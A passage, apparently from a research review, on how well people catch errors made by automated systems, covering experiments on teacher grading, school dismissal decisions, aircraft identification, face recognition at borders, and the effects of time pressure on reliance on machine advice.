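When the mark was too lenient, the remaining gap averaged 1.81 points under the AI label and 1.93 under the human one. This difference is not statistically significant, but its adjusted interval, −0.63 to 0.41 points, is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. The researchers report that a joint analysis found a significant difference between the harsh and lenient cases. Under both labels, teachers corrected lenient marks less fully than harsh ones, perhaps because they were more willing to raise a student's mark than to lower it.

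Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because harshness made the AI seem competent. In their analysis, ratings of the grader's ability account for 73 percent of the effect. This explanation is doubtful because teachers gave these ratings after entering their own mark, so they may have been partly justifying a decision they had already made. Teachers also rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague in both the harsh and the lenient case, so it is hard to see how they could have deferred to it because they thought it more able. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that this mismatch between attitudes and behaviour was the most surprising finding, and that distrust had not made the teachers more vigilant.

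A set of Dutch experiments also tests whether harshness generally makes people defer to machines. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked participants to act as board members of a fictional secondary school that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, participants saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, always had a favourable or mixed evaluation, while one of the others had a negative one. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95 percent accurate.

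In the first study, with 605 members of the public, 11.5 percent dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9 percent when it came from consultants. In the second, with 904 participants, the figures were 10.8 and 9.5 percent. The pooled figures are 11.1 percent for the algorithm and 10.5 percent for the consultants. Given the margin of error, the true figure for the algorithm could be anywhere from about 8 to 15 percent if the consultants' figure is right. Roughly eight in ten participants instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

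The third study repeated the task with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants, by 4.8 to 8.6 percent. None of the three studies found automation bias, which the researchers define as a greater tendency to follow an algorithm than an equivalent human expert when other evidence contradicts both, although the term appears in the paper's title.

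In these studies, calling the adviser an algorithm did not make participants more likely to follow the advice. The results do not show that participants were good at catching errors. The teachers are fictional, so nobody can say which of them would have performed worst or calculate how often participants caught a mistake. If the scores really were 95 percent accurate, many of the participants who ignored them may have made the wrong choice.

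The civil servants took part in February 2021, shortly after the Dutch government resigned over a childcare benefits scandal that involved a discriminatory algorithm. About a third of them mentioned the case when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc believe the scandal explains the civil servants' reluctance to follow the algorithm. They point out that among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the difference was smaller (6.9 against 8.8 percent) and not statistically significant. This is weak support for their explanation, because the difference ran in the same direction and a group of 498 is too small to detect a modest effect.

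Harshness alone cannot explain the Greek result, since a score of 4 out of 10 for a well-regarded teacher is also harsh. The tasks also differed in other ways. Dutch participants could side with a personnel officer who had praised the teacher, whereas the Greek teachers had only a checklist. A dismissal is more serious than a low mark on one exercise, and may have made people more careful about both kinds of advice. Neither experiment varied these features, so the results do not show which of them matters.

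### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers might also follow a system's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned, a tendency called selective adherence. To test for it, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave the lowest-scoring teacher in their second study either a typical Dutch surname or El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch citizens of Moroccan descent. Among 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 percent dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6 percent when she had a Dutch one.

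The evidence is weak. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), though the researchers had predicted its direction in advance. When they restricted the analysis to participants who had read the task properly, the difference shrank to 9.5 against 7 percent and was no longer significant. The civil servants in the third study, by contrast, dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name less often (5.0 against 8.3 percent). The benefits scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination. They may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially because the invitation came from a government-owned research programme.

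The researchers found no sign that an algorithm made selective adherence worse, as they had feared it would by making a prejudiced decision seem objective. In the second study, the Moroccan name raised dismissals from 6.2 to 12.9 percent when consultants had produced the score, but only from 10.6 to 11.6 percent when an algorithm had. The smaller increase with the algorithm is the opposite of what the researchers predicted, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

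Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite American experiments by Green and Chen in which participants followed a risk score more closely when it was high for a black defendant or low for a white one. Those experiments compared the score with no advice, so they support selective adherence but cannot show whether it is stronger when the advice comes from a machine rather than a person. An algorithm that is equally accurate for every group could still lead to unequal decisions if reviewers correct its mistakes more often for one group than for another.

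### What people know about the adviser

When participants do not know how accurate an adviser is, they may use the label to guess. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this by varying whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it had undergone extensive testing and training or was still in training. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. In most of the ten rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

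Participants changed their answers most often for the well-tested human, but when the adviser was still in training, they changed them more often for the AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may consider even an unfinished algorithm better than a human who might make mistakes. This fits the first two Dutch studies, in which everyone read the same accuracy figure and the source made no detectable difference. It is harder to reconcile with the face-matching experiment, in which volunteers had no accuracy figure but were still influenced about equally by both sources. Whether the algorithm had been tested made little difference to people with below-average trust in AI, while those with more trust were considerably more likely to follow a tested one.

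These figures measure how often people changed their answers, and many of those changes corrected a mistake. That complicates the paper's main claim, which is about how responses to AI advice vary with background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a progression from algorithm aversion through automation bias to balanced judgement. But people who change fewer answers are not necessarily better at telling good advice from bad. More persuasively, Horowitz and Kahn report that among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of changes that were for the better rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as background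 in AI increased.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in training. They changed their answers at similar rates for AI and human advisers (6.5 and 6.1 percent). Among the young members of the public, neither the source nor the amount of testing made a significant difference. The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high for both groups without explaining the discrepancy, so the comparisons are more reliable than the rates themselves.

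### Skill and the chance to check

The table below lists the main comparisons. Their outcomes differ too much to average, and only the Greek marks and the labels on different-person pairs directly measure the failure to correct an error.

| Experiment | Participants | Outcome | Machine label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues | 223 volunteers who saw labels | Rise in false matches when the label changed from "different people" to "same person" | 8.7 points | 8.3 points |
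| Goulas and colleagues, harsh mark | 677 teachers | Remaining gap in the mark | 1.58 points | 1.38 points |
| Goulas and colleagues, lenient mark | 662 teachers | Remaining gap in the mark | 1.81 points | 1.93 points |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, studies 1 and 2 | 1,509 members of the public | Followed a score that other evidence contradicted | 11.1% | 10.5% |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, study 3 | 1,345 civil servants | Followed a score that other evidence contradicted | 4.8% | 8.6% |
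| Kahn and colleagues, public | 702 young adults | Changed their answer after advice | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 236 cadets | Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 6.1% |

Skilled people may make fewer mistakes with bad advice without treating machines and humans more equally. In the easier aircraft rounds, in which participants could check the picture against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. These estimates adjust for practice scores, background in AI, attitudes, age and sex. They imply catch rates of roughly 92 and 82 percent. (The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, which are shares of a larger set of rounds that includes correct advice.)

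Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' advantage, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. Other explanations are plausible. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took part three years after the public, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77 percent of practice aircraft right compared with the public's 52 percent, and a statistical adjustment may not remove all of that difference. Since the researchers counted these errors only for AI advice, the results do not show whether cadets catch a machine's errors more often than a human analyst's.

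In the same analysis, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. But that figure may be unreliable. According to the paper, it covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, participants had a four-in-nine chance of receiving AI advice, so 702 people with five easier rounds each should have produced about 1,560 rounds with AI advice of any kind, close to the 1,592 in the analysis. If those 1,592 include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, the 45 percent counts people who simply kept a correct answer. The rates of both kinds of error are therefore uncertain, although the difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is probably real.

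Despite their professional experience, the Greek teachers deferred more to the AI than to a person when a mark was too harsh. The difference between the AI and human labels was 0.30 points overall, 0.44 among teachers with postgraduate degrees, and 0.49 among those most confident with technology. These subgroup estimates are too uncertain to show that education or confidence makes deference worse, but they give an agency reason to doubt that hiring more qualified or more technically confident reviewers will solve the problem.

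How to interpret deference also depends on whether the reviewer could check the answer. The Greek teachers could work out the correct mark from the checklist, so those who left a large gap had evidence that the original mark was wrong. The volunteers in Maryland had only two photographs to compare and misjudged about a quarter of the pairs even without labels, so it was reasonable for them to give some weight to another opinion, although the labels were right only half the time. In the harder aircraft rounds, which hid one of the identifying features completely, participants changed their answers about four percentage points more often after advice from either source.

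The clearest case of people correcting a machine less than a person comes from the Greek study, where the answer was easiest to check. The experiments do not support the idea that a machine label has the most influence when people cannot check the advice. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue in real marking could either increase reliance on AI or make teachers judge more independently. Their result concerns teachers' reluctance to overrule an error they could see, and does not show how many errors they would miss.

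### Speed and repeated errors

None of these studies reports how long people took to correct an error. Howard and colleagues set no time limit, and most of their volunteers finished the whole booklet within 15 minutes. Horowitz and Kahn limited the time for the initial identification but did not report how quickly participants changed their answers. In their first two studies, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc used completion times only to exclude people who finished the survey in under three minutes. The experiments therefore provide evidence on whether and how far people correct machine errors, but not on whether they correct them sooner than human errors.

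These experiments also show little about what happens when the same adviser keeps making the same mistake. Each Greek teacher reviewed one mark, and each Dutch participant made one decision about dismissal. A benefit official may see hundreds of flags from one system and learn where it fails, or become so used to the flags being right that she stops checking them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that repeated experience with accurate systems would make officials more deferential than the people in their studies. They recommend experiments in which participants use the same algorithm many times, so that researchers can track how trust changes.

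## Experiments on catching face recognition errors

An officer who supervises an automatic passport gate usually checks only the software's decisions, not a colleague's. In experiments that imitate this job, people have caught between about half and four fifths of wrong matches. They have also rejected so many correct decisions that, in several experiments, the software alone would have made fewer mistakes.

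### Comparing faces without a computer

Reviewers can correct only the mistakes they notice, so it matters how well they match faces unaided. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested this at the Sydney passport office on a normal working day. Thirty officers sat at their desks while students approached one at a time. For each student, the officer saw a photograph for ten seconds and decided whether it showed that student. Officers wrongly rejected 6 percent of the genuine photographs and accepted 14 percent of those that showed someone else.

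Real fraud is probably harder to spot. The genuine photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to choose each impostor's photograph from just 17 students of the same sex. Someone who buys a stolen passport can look for an owner who resembles him. Two years later, the researchers gave 27 officers and 38 students a test with older photographs. Together, they recognised only 71 percent of same-person pairs but rejected 89 percent of different-person pairs.

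The officers had worked in the job for an average of more than eight years, and nearly all had taken a short course in comparing faces, but neither the experience nor the training seems to have helped much. They scored 79.2 percent on the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard set of 40 pairs, while the general population averages 81.3 percent. Judging from the published figures, the officers' true average is probably between six points below the public's and two points above it. Length of service did not predict accuracy, perhaps because, as White and colleagues point out, officers rarely find out whether a decision was right. Accuracy varied widely between officers, and some made no mistakes.

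### Choosing from a list of candidates

In a one-to-many search, the software often returns a candidate list of the database faces that most resemble the person being searched for, and a reviewer decides whether any of them is that person. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) recreated the check that Australian passport staff use to find people applying under a second name. The software searched more than a million passport photographs and displayed the eight most similar to the applicant's. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar candidate with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or answer that the applicant was absent.

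The 24 review staff, whose daily work included such checks, were right 48.1 percent of the time, and the 48 untrained participants 47.6 percent. Since half of the lists did not include the applicant, someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50 percent and found no fraud. Seven specialist examiners did much better, at 69.1 percent. They wrongly answered "absent" about as often as the others, but when they chose a face, it was more often the right one.

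Natural ability may matter as much as specialist experience. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, scored 76 percent on the same test. The groups were too small for the difference between their score and the examiners' to mean much.

The task is difficult partly because the software is good at finding lookalikes. The photographs of the same person were typically six to ten years apart, but ageing cannot explain the errors on lists that did not contain the applicant. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the size of the database, since a search of a million faces finds more convincing lookalikes than a researcher can find in a small collection.

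They also suggest halving a program's benchmark score to estimate the accuracy of software and reviewer together. In tests with police photographs, the program they used placed the right person in its top eight about 90 percent of the time, so the combined estimate would be 45 percent. This estimate is rough because the benchmark covers only searches for people who are in the database, while the staff's 48 percent also includes lists without the applicant. It would be better to multiply the benchmark score by how often staff picked out the applicant when the applicant was on the list.

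Some programs also display a confidence score beside each candidate. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a perpetrator's face with three candidates, each with a randomly assigned score. Participants tended to rate the candidate with the high score as looking most like the perpetrator. A reviewer who sees the score first may therefore wrongly believe that she has confirmed it independently.

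### Wrong labels on the screen

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, ran three experiments with 30 students each to test how well people catch wrong outputs. Every student judged 210 pairs of faces, of which 15 showed different people. A label in the corner of the screen read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60 percent of the labels were right, 20 percent were wrong and 20 percent were unresolved.

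In the first experiment, the researchers told students to ignore the labels, but the students were still less accurate when a label was wrong. Their accuracy on same-person pairs was 81 percent with a correct label and 72 percent with a wrong one. On different-person pairs, it was 69 and 61 percent. In the second experiment, the researchers told a new group that some labels were wrong and that they should check each pair carefully. The gaps were wider, at 85 and 66 percent on same-person pairs and 70 and 48 percent on different-person pairs. These students accepted about half of the different-person pairs that were wrongly labeled as the same person. Accuracy with wrong labels was lower than in the first experiment, but the difference narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance.

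The third experiment more closely resembled work with a reliable system. Students saw no wrong labels for the first two thirds of the session, and during the first third they learned after each pair whether they had been right. When wrong labels appeared, accuracy was 25 points lower on same-person pairs and 39 points lower on different-person pairs than with correct labels. The larger figure is imprecise because each student saw only one different-person pair with a wrong label. But students did significantly worse on wrong labels overall than those in the first experiment, which suggests that a run of correct outputs makes the next error harder to catch.

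Labels also have more influence when the faces are harder to see. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, used nearly the same task as Howard and colleagues' earlier comparison of human and computer labels. Of 150 volunteers, 49 saw pairs without labels, 51 saw labelled pairs, and 50 saw labelled pairs with a digital mask over the lower part of one face. The labels were right half of the time. The difference in criterion between "same person" and "different people" labels was 0.21 without masks and 0.45 with them. The two labelled groups were equally confident in their answers, although the masks reduced accuracy, so volunteers apparently did not notice how much they were relying on the label.

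In a second study, with 497 volunteers, the researchers told some people that the algorithm was right 65 percent of the time and others that it was right 95 percent of the time, though it was still right only half of the time. With masked faces, the criterion difference was now 0.16 and 0.25. Barragan and colleagues conclude that reviewers should learn that algorithms make errors. The catch rates in the table, which come from the published rates at which people accepted each kind of pair, are less encouraging.

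| Experiment | People who saw labels | Wrong "same" labels caught | Wrong "different" labels caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to ignore labels | 30 | 61% | 72% |
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to check labels | 30 | 48% | 66% |
| Barragan and colleagues, no masks | 51 | 79% | 75% |
| Barragan and colleagues, masks | 50 | 67% | 52% |
| Barragan and colleagues, masks, told 65% accurate | 162 | 71% | 59% |
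| Barragan and colleagues, masks, told 95% accurate | 172 | 68% | 61% |

Volunteers who knew an accuracy figure caught hardly more of the false matches, which matter more than missed matches to a police force worried about arresting the wrong person. The criterion difference shrank mainly because these volunteers gave less weight to the label "different people". They caught more of the cases where that label was wrong, but they also judged 21 to 24 percent of the correctly labeled pairs to be the same person, compared with 13 percent in the first study.

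Researchers invented the errors used to measure all of these catch rates. Barragan and colleagues acknowledge that modern commercial software would have judged every pair in the mask studies correctly. They expect the false matches it does make to be harder for people to detect, because those are likely to involve two people who look alike.

### Rare impostors

People miss more targets when targets are rare, a tendency psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed about a quarter of different-person pairs when these made up half of the test, and nearly half of them when they made up a tenth.

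One reason is that the most accurate criterion, calculated earlier for flagged pairs, depends in the same way on the share of all pairs that are genuine. The invented reviewer with a d′ of 1.35 misses 25 percent of impostors when half of the pairs are genuine. If 90 percent are genuine and both kinds of mistake matter equally, her most accurate criterion is

ln(0.1/0.9) / 1.35 = −1.63,

and she should miss 83 percent of impostors. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. At that rate, she would make the fewest mistakes by approving practically everyone. Some of the low-prevalence effect may therefore be a sensible response to the odds, which is unwelcome to an agency that considers one missed impostor far worse than one delayed traveller.

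A good automatic gate makes the problem more extreme. According to Fysh and Bindemann, the European border agency Frontex projected that gates would accept 0.1 percent of impostors and reject 5 to 10 percent of genuine travellers. If one traveller in 400 were an impostor, then among 400,000 travellers the gates would stop 999 of the 1,000 impostors and, at the lower rejection rate, about 20,000 genuine travellers. An officer checking the people who had passed would have to find one impostor among roughly 379,000. A second officer, checking the people the gates had stopped, would find that 95 percent were genuine. Although both officers use the same software, the first would have good reason to trust it and the second to doubt it.

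Mueller and colleagues combined rare impostors with a real face recognition program. Londoners judged 160 pairs of faces, 16 of which showed different people, first without help and then with the program's output. For that output, 54 people saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, and 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount. But the group that saw only verdicts leaned further towards accepting a match, and became overconfident about pairs that were difficult for the program. People who saw scores changed their minds less when the score was close to the threshold.

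The researchers conclude that a bare verdict biases people towards a match. But a further 111 participants, who never saw any computer output, leaned towards a match about as much as the verdict group did in its unaided judgements, and more than the score group. The difference between the verdict and score groups may therefore come more from the scores counteracting the effect of rare impostors than from the verdicts adding to it. Unlike the random scores in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, these scores indicated how difficult each pair was. The program made no errors on these faces, so the experiment cannot show whether scores help people catch errors.

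### Teams that do worse than the software

None of Mueller's participants matched the program's perfect record, although the researchers had told them that it was more than 99.9 percent accurate. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) had found the same problem with software that made errors. The software's verdicts came from a real program, but the researchers reversed some that had been close to its threshold. Across five experiments, most people improved when they saw the verdicts, but on average they still did worse than the software alone. They missed some of its errors and overruled many of its correct decisions. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, by Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, compared these results with statistical models of how two judges might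 combine their opinions. The participants' performance resembled that of some of the least efficient models.

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports results for 101 of the original participants. They judged 75.8 percent of pairs correctly on their own and 85.0 percent with software that was 97.6 percent accurate. The software made two errors in 84 pairs, while the assisted participants made an average of 12.6. At most two of those 12.6 mistakes came from accepting the software's errors, so participants overruled an average of at least 10.6 of its 82 correct verdicts, or about 13 percent.

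In a new experiment with 160 people and software that was 95 percent accurate, Carragher and colleagues again found that people working with the software were, on average, less accurate than the software alone. People who trusted automation more, relative to their confidence in themselves, improved more. But a reviewer who always followed this software would score 95 percent without catching a single error, so this result doesn't show that agencies need more trusting reviewers. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how many errors people catch when there are so few to find. In a test with two errors in 84 pairs, a participant who caught both would score 2.4 points more than an otherwise identical participant who caught neither. A few people in the newer experiment got every pair right, so it is possible to correct the software's errors without overturning its correct decisions.

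These results are compatible with the evidence that labels sway people, because someone who gives some weight to both the label and her own impression will reject some correct labels and accept some wrong ones. In the second experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, students rejected 15 percent of correct "same" labels and accepted 52 percent of wrong ones. Automation bias and algorithm aversion can therefore appear in the same person within an hour, and an agency that reduces one may worsen the other.

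### Shared and separate errors

The number of software errors a reviewer can catch depends on her overall accuracy and on how much her errors overlap with the software's. Suppose the software misjudges 50 of 1,000 pairs of faces, and a reviewer working alone would misjudge 200. If their errors are independent, she will also misjudge about 10 of those 50 pairs, which leaves about 40 errors she can catch. If their errors overlap heavily because the same faces are difficult for both, she might misjudge 40 of the 50 and be able to catch only 10.

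| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the software gets wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Software errors the reviewer can see | 40 | 10 |
| Correct verdicts she wrongly doubts | 190 | 160 |
| Mistakes left if she acts on every doubt | 200 | 200 |
| Mistakes left if she acts on half of her justified doubts and one in 20 of the others | about 40 | 53 |

The last row assumes that she is usually more certain when her doubt is justified. If the errors are independent, she catches 20 mistakes and introduces nine or ten, so the team does better than the software. If the errors overlap, she catches five and introduces eight, so the agency would make fewer mistakes without her, even though her eyesight, judgement and habits are the same.

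*A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) examined how much real human and machine errors overlap. The researchers ran two face recognition programs on 5,460 pairs of face images. At least one program was wrong on 363 pairs, declaring a false match in 126 and failing to recognise the same person in 237. Groups of three online participants then judged these 363 pairs, along with 180 that both programs had got right, without seeing any computer output.

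The groups' average answer was wrong on only six of the 126 false matches, so in principle they could have corrected 95 percent of them. They did much worse on pairs that showed the same person, rejecting roughly 30 percent. Most of these were pairs that the software had also rejected, and the groups were especially likely to be wrong when both programs had failed. Mueller and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern. People's ratings of how alike two faces looked correlated moderately with the program's scores, at 0.54 for same-person pairs and 0.43 for different-person pairs, but 16 different-person pairs are too few to establish that the second correlation is lower. A bad photograph or a face that has aged a lot may mislead both people and software, whereas software sometimes confuses two faces that people can easily tell apart.

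Participants in the Spanish study were less certain about false matches when the two people appeared similar in gender and ethnicity. Errors were easier to correct when the two programs disagreed or a similarity score was close to the threshold. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues calculated that 546 human judgements would correct 148 errors if people were sent such pairs first, compared with 27 if these clues were ignored.

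The 95 percent figure is probably close to a best case. The researchers set a threshold that treated false matches and missed matches as equally serious. A stricter threshold removes many of the easy false matches and leaves a larger share of lookalikes. A search of a million passports also selects lookalikes by design, and review staff in Australia were right less than half of the time in that task. An agency that assigns one officer to each flag also loses the benefit of averaging three opinions. In the Spanish study, white participants misjudged 10 percent of pairs of white faces and 45 percent of pairs of black faces, while black participants misjudged 55 percent of the white pairs and 4 percent of the black pairs.

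One experiment suggests that overlap between human and software errors may matter less in practice. According to Mueller and colleagues, Carragher and Hancock placed the software's errors either on pairs that people found easy or on pairs that they found hard, and assisted performance was the same. Perhaps people failed to correct the software even on easy pairs. The errors may also have been too few among the many pairs to noticeably change overall performance.

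### Students and trained officers

Most of this evidence comes from students and paid volunteers. They seem to be a reasonable substitute for ordinary officers in comparing two faces, since the Australian staff did no better than untrained people on either the Glasgow test or the candidate lists. However, Mueller and colleagues cite a German study in which passport officers outperformed novices, though those who had served longer did worse. Students and volunteers are a poor substitute for specialist examiners.

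Students are a weaker guide to how much evidence an officer demands before accepting a match. A volunteer loses nothing by accepting an impostor, but an officer may fear an inquiry, which Mueller and colleagues think could make border officials less inclined to accept a match. The officers in Sydney took much longer over each pair than the students when they could set their own pace, so they may also have been trying harder. But fear of missing an impostor does not necessarily remove the effect of impostors being rare, since other researchers have found that effect among professionals too.

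Only tests in the workplace can measure these differences and the effects of long experience with one system. White and colleagues propose inserting known matches into the candidate lists that staff review. Agencies could also insert known false matches to measure how often their own reviewers catch them while working at their normal pace and with errors as rare as usual.

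## Studies of time pressure and caseload

A reviewer with 60 cases in a 480-minute shift has eight minutes for each. If a third of the staff leave and the number of incoming cases stays the same, each remaining reviewer has 90 cases, and the time for each falls by a third, to 5.3 minutes. If opening the file and recording the decision always take three minutes, the time left for examining the evidence falls by more than half, from five minutes to 2.3.

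An agency can preserve the time reviewers spend on each case by letting cases wait. Suppose 30 reviewers handled 1,800 cases a day and 10 of them leave. At the same pace, the remaining 20 can handle 1,200, so the backlog grows by 600 a day and reaches 12,000 after 20 working days. The agency could also raise the system's threshold so that it flags fewer cases, but this would produce more false negatives. A border post has less choice when people are queuing at the desk.

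Most experiments on time pressure cover seconds, while studies of working officials cover hours or whole caseloads. Both suggest that people examine less when they have less time, but their findings conflict on whether people also rely more on a machine.

### Faces shown for two, five or ten seconds

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested 129 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant judged 78 pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person. A third of the pairs stayed on the screen for two seconds, a third for five and a third for ten. After the faces disappeared, participants answered "same" or "different" and said whether they were guessing, fairly sure or certain. They then saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system and gave a final answer, without seeing the faces again.

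The verdicts came from a real program that had judged every pair correctly. The researchers reversed six verdicts, two for each viewing time, which lowered the system's accuracy to 92.3 percent. They told participants this figure.

Accuracy rose from 65.3 percent before the advice to 78.9 percent after it. The table breaks this down by viewing time. The accuracy before advice is calculated from the published averages, and the last column shows the drop in accuracy, as a share of its starting level, on the pairs the system got wrong.

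| Viewing time | Right before advice | Right after advice | Answers changed | Fall on the system's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31% |

The advice helped most when people had the least time. It added 14.8 points when they had two seconds and 12.2 when they had ten, a statistically significant difference. As in earlier experiments without time pressure, people working with the system were less accurate than the system alone.

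Hua and colleagues interpret the changed answers as evidence that people relied more on the system under time pressure. But they also note that people with less time made more mistakes at first and so disagreed with the system more often. Judging from the published figures, participants switched to the system's answer in about half of their disagreements with it at two and five seconds, and in about 46 percent at ten. Much of the increase in changed answers therefore comes from the additional initial mistakes, and the rest from a slightly greater willingness to accept the system's answer.

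On the six pairs that the system got wrong, participants switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one in 138 of 774 judgements. This and the percentage falls in the table imply that they were right about 45 percent of the time before the advice and 27 percent after. Before the advice, they were right about 67 percent of the time on the other pairs, so the system's errors were on faces that people also found hard. The researchers had reversed the verdicts closest to the program's threshold, which probably explains the overlap.

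Accuracy on the six pairs, averaged over the first and final answers, was significantly lower at shorter viewing times. Based on the published figures, participants also appear to have let more of the system's errors stand at two seconds than at ten, but part of that difference existed before they saw any advice. Hua and colleagues had predicted that the advice itself would do more damage under time pressure, but they found no significant effect. With only two wrong verdicts per viewing time, the experiment could easily have missed one. The margin of error on the gap between 44 and 31 percent is roughly plus or minus 13 points.

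Participants' certainty mattered more clearly. When the system was wrong, participants switched to its answer 33 percent of the time if they had been guessing and 7 percent of the time if they had been certain. These percentages include cases where they already agreed with the system and so could not switch. Participants were certain of 34 percent of their answers before the advice and 44 percent after it. A supervisor who asked reviewers how sure they were would partly be measuring whether the system had agreed with them.

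An earlier experiment by the same researchers gives some reason for caution. It had a large sample and was preregistered, meaning they published their predictions and methods in advance. The results followed the predicted pattern but were not statistically significant. Participants did unexpectedly well without help, so the researchers suspected that the faces had been too easy. They chose harder pairs for the new experiment and preregistered it too. This was legitimate, but the evidence for greater reliance still comes from only one of the two experiments.

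The experiment also differs from a busy office. It limited how long people could look but not how long they could think, and nobody could look again after seeing the verdict. An officer can look back at the passport, though a long queue may discourage it. Hua and colleagues report target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control, and they note that people with no time limit usually match a pair of faces in five or six seconds. A ten-second limit therefore creates hardly any pressure. Hua and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with one time limit for the whole session, which would better resemble a shift with too many cases. Earlier research found that such a limit can do more harm than a limit on each decision.

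### Screening luggage against the clock

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) found that time pressure did not increase reliance on an automated aid. In the study, 45 people without screening experience looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Some had five seconds per bag and others had ten. Participants saw the whole image briefly, then moved a small window over it with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of each bag they searched. In half of the session, an automated aid first labeled each bag as containing a threat or not. The aid was right 85 percent of the time, and eight of every nine errors were false alarms.

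Participants with ten seconds per bag judged 90.4 percent of bags correctly, and those with five seconds judged 83.7 percent correctly. Most of the additional errors were missed weapons, as accuracy fell by 9.4 points on bags that contained a weapon and by 4.0 points on bags that did not. Participants with five seconds moved the window faster but still searched less of the harmless bags before declaring them safe.

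In signal detection terms, sensitivity fell from 2.81 to 1.96, and the criterion moved from −0.24 to −0.05, so participants demanded more evidence before reporting a threat. The scoring rule probably contributed to this shift, because running out of time counted as answering "no threat".

The aid shortened the search of harmless bags too, but time pressure did not make people rely on it more. Rieger and colleagues suggest that this was sensible, because the aid was right 85 percent of the time and people were right about 88 percent of the time without it. This explanation fits the participants who had ten seconds better than those who had five. The aid alone had a sensitivity of 2.59, lower than that of the ten-second group but well above that of the five-second group. The five-second group could have gained by relying on the aid more, but apparently did not do so. However, the experiment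 had only 45 participants, so it might have missed a modest increase in reliance.

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) did find that people depended more on an automated aid under time pressure. Their participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task, and depending more on the aid improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Rieger and colleagues think the results may differ because earlier experiments of this kind set much tighter time limits, which may have left people with little choice but to rely on the aid. Difficulty seems to have a similar effect even without time pressure. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people classifying shapes sought automated help more often, and were more influenced by it, when the task was hard.

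An increase in reliance can improve overall results while leaving more of the machine's errors in place. Let *a* be the reviewer's accuracy without help, *s* the system's accuracy and *w* the share of disagreements in which she gives way. If her errors are independent of the system's, then

catch rate = *a*(1 − *w*)

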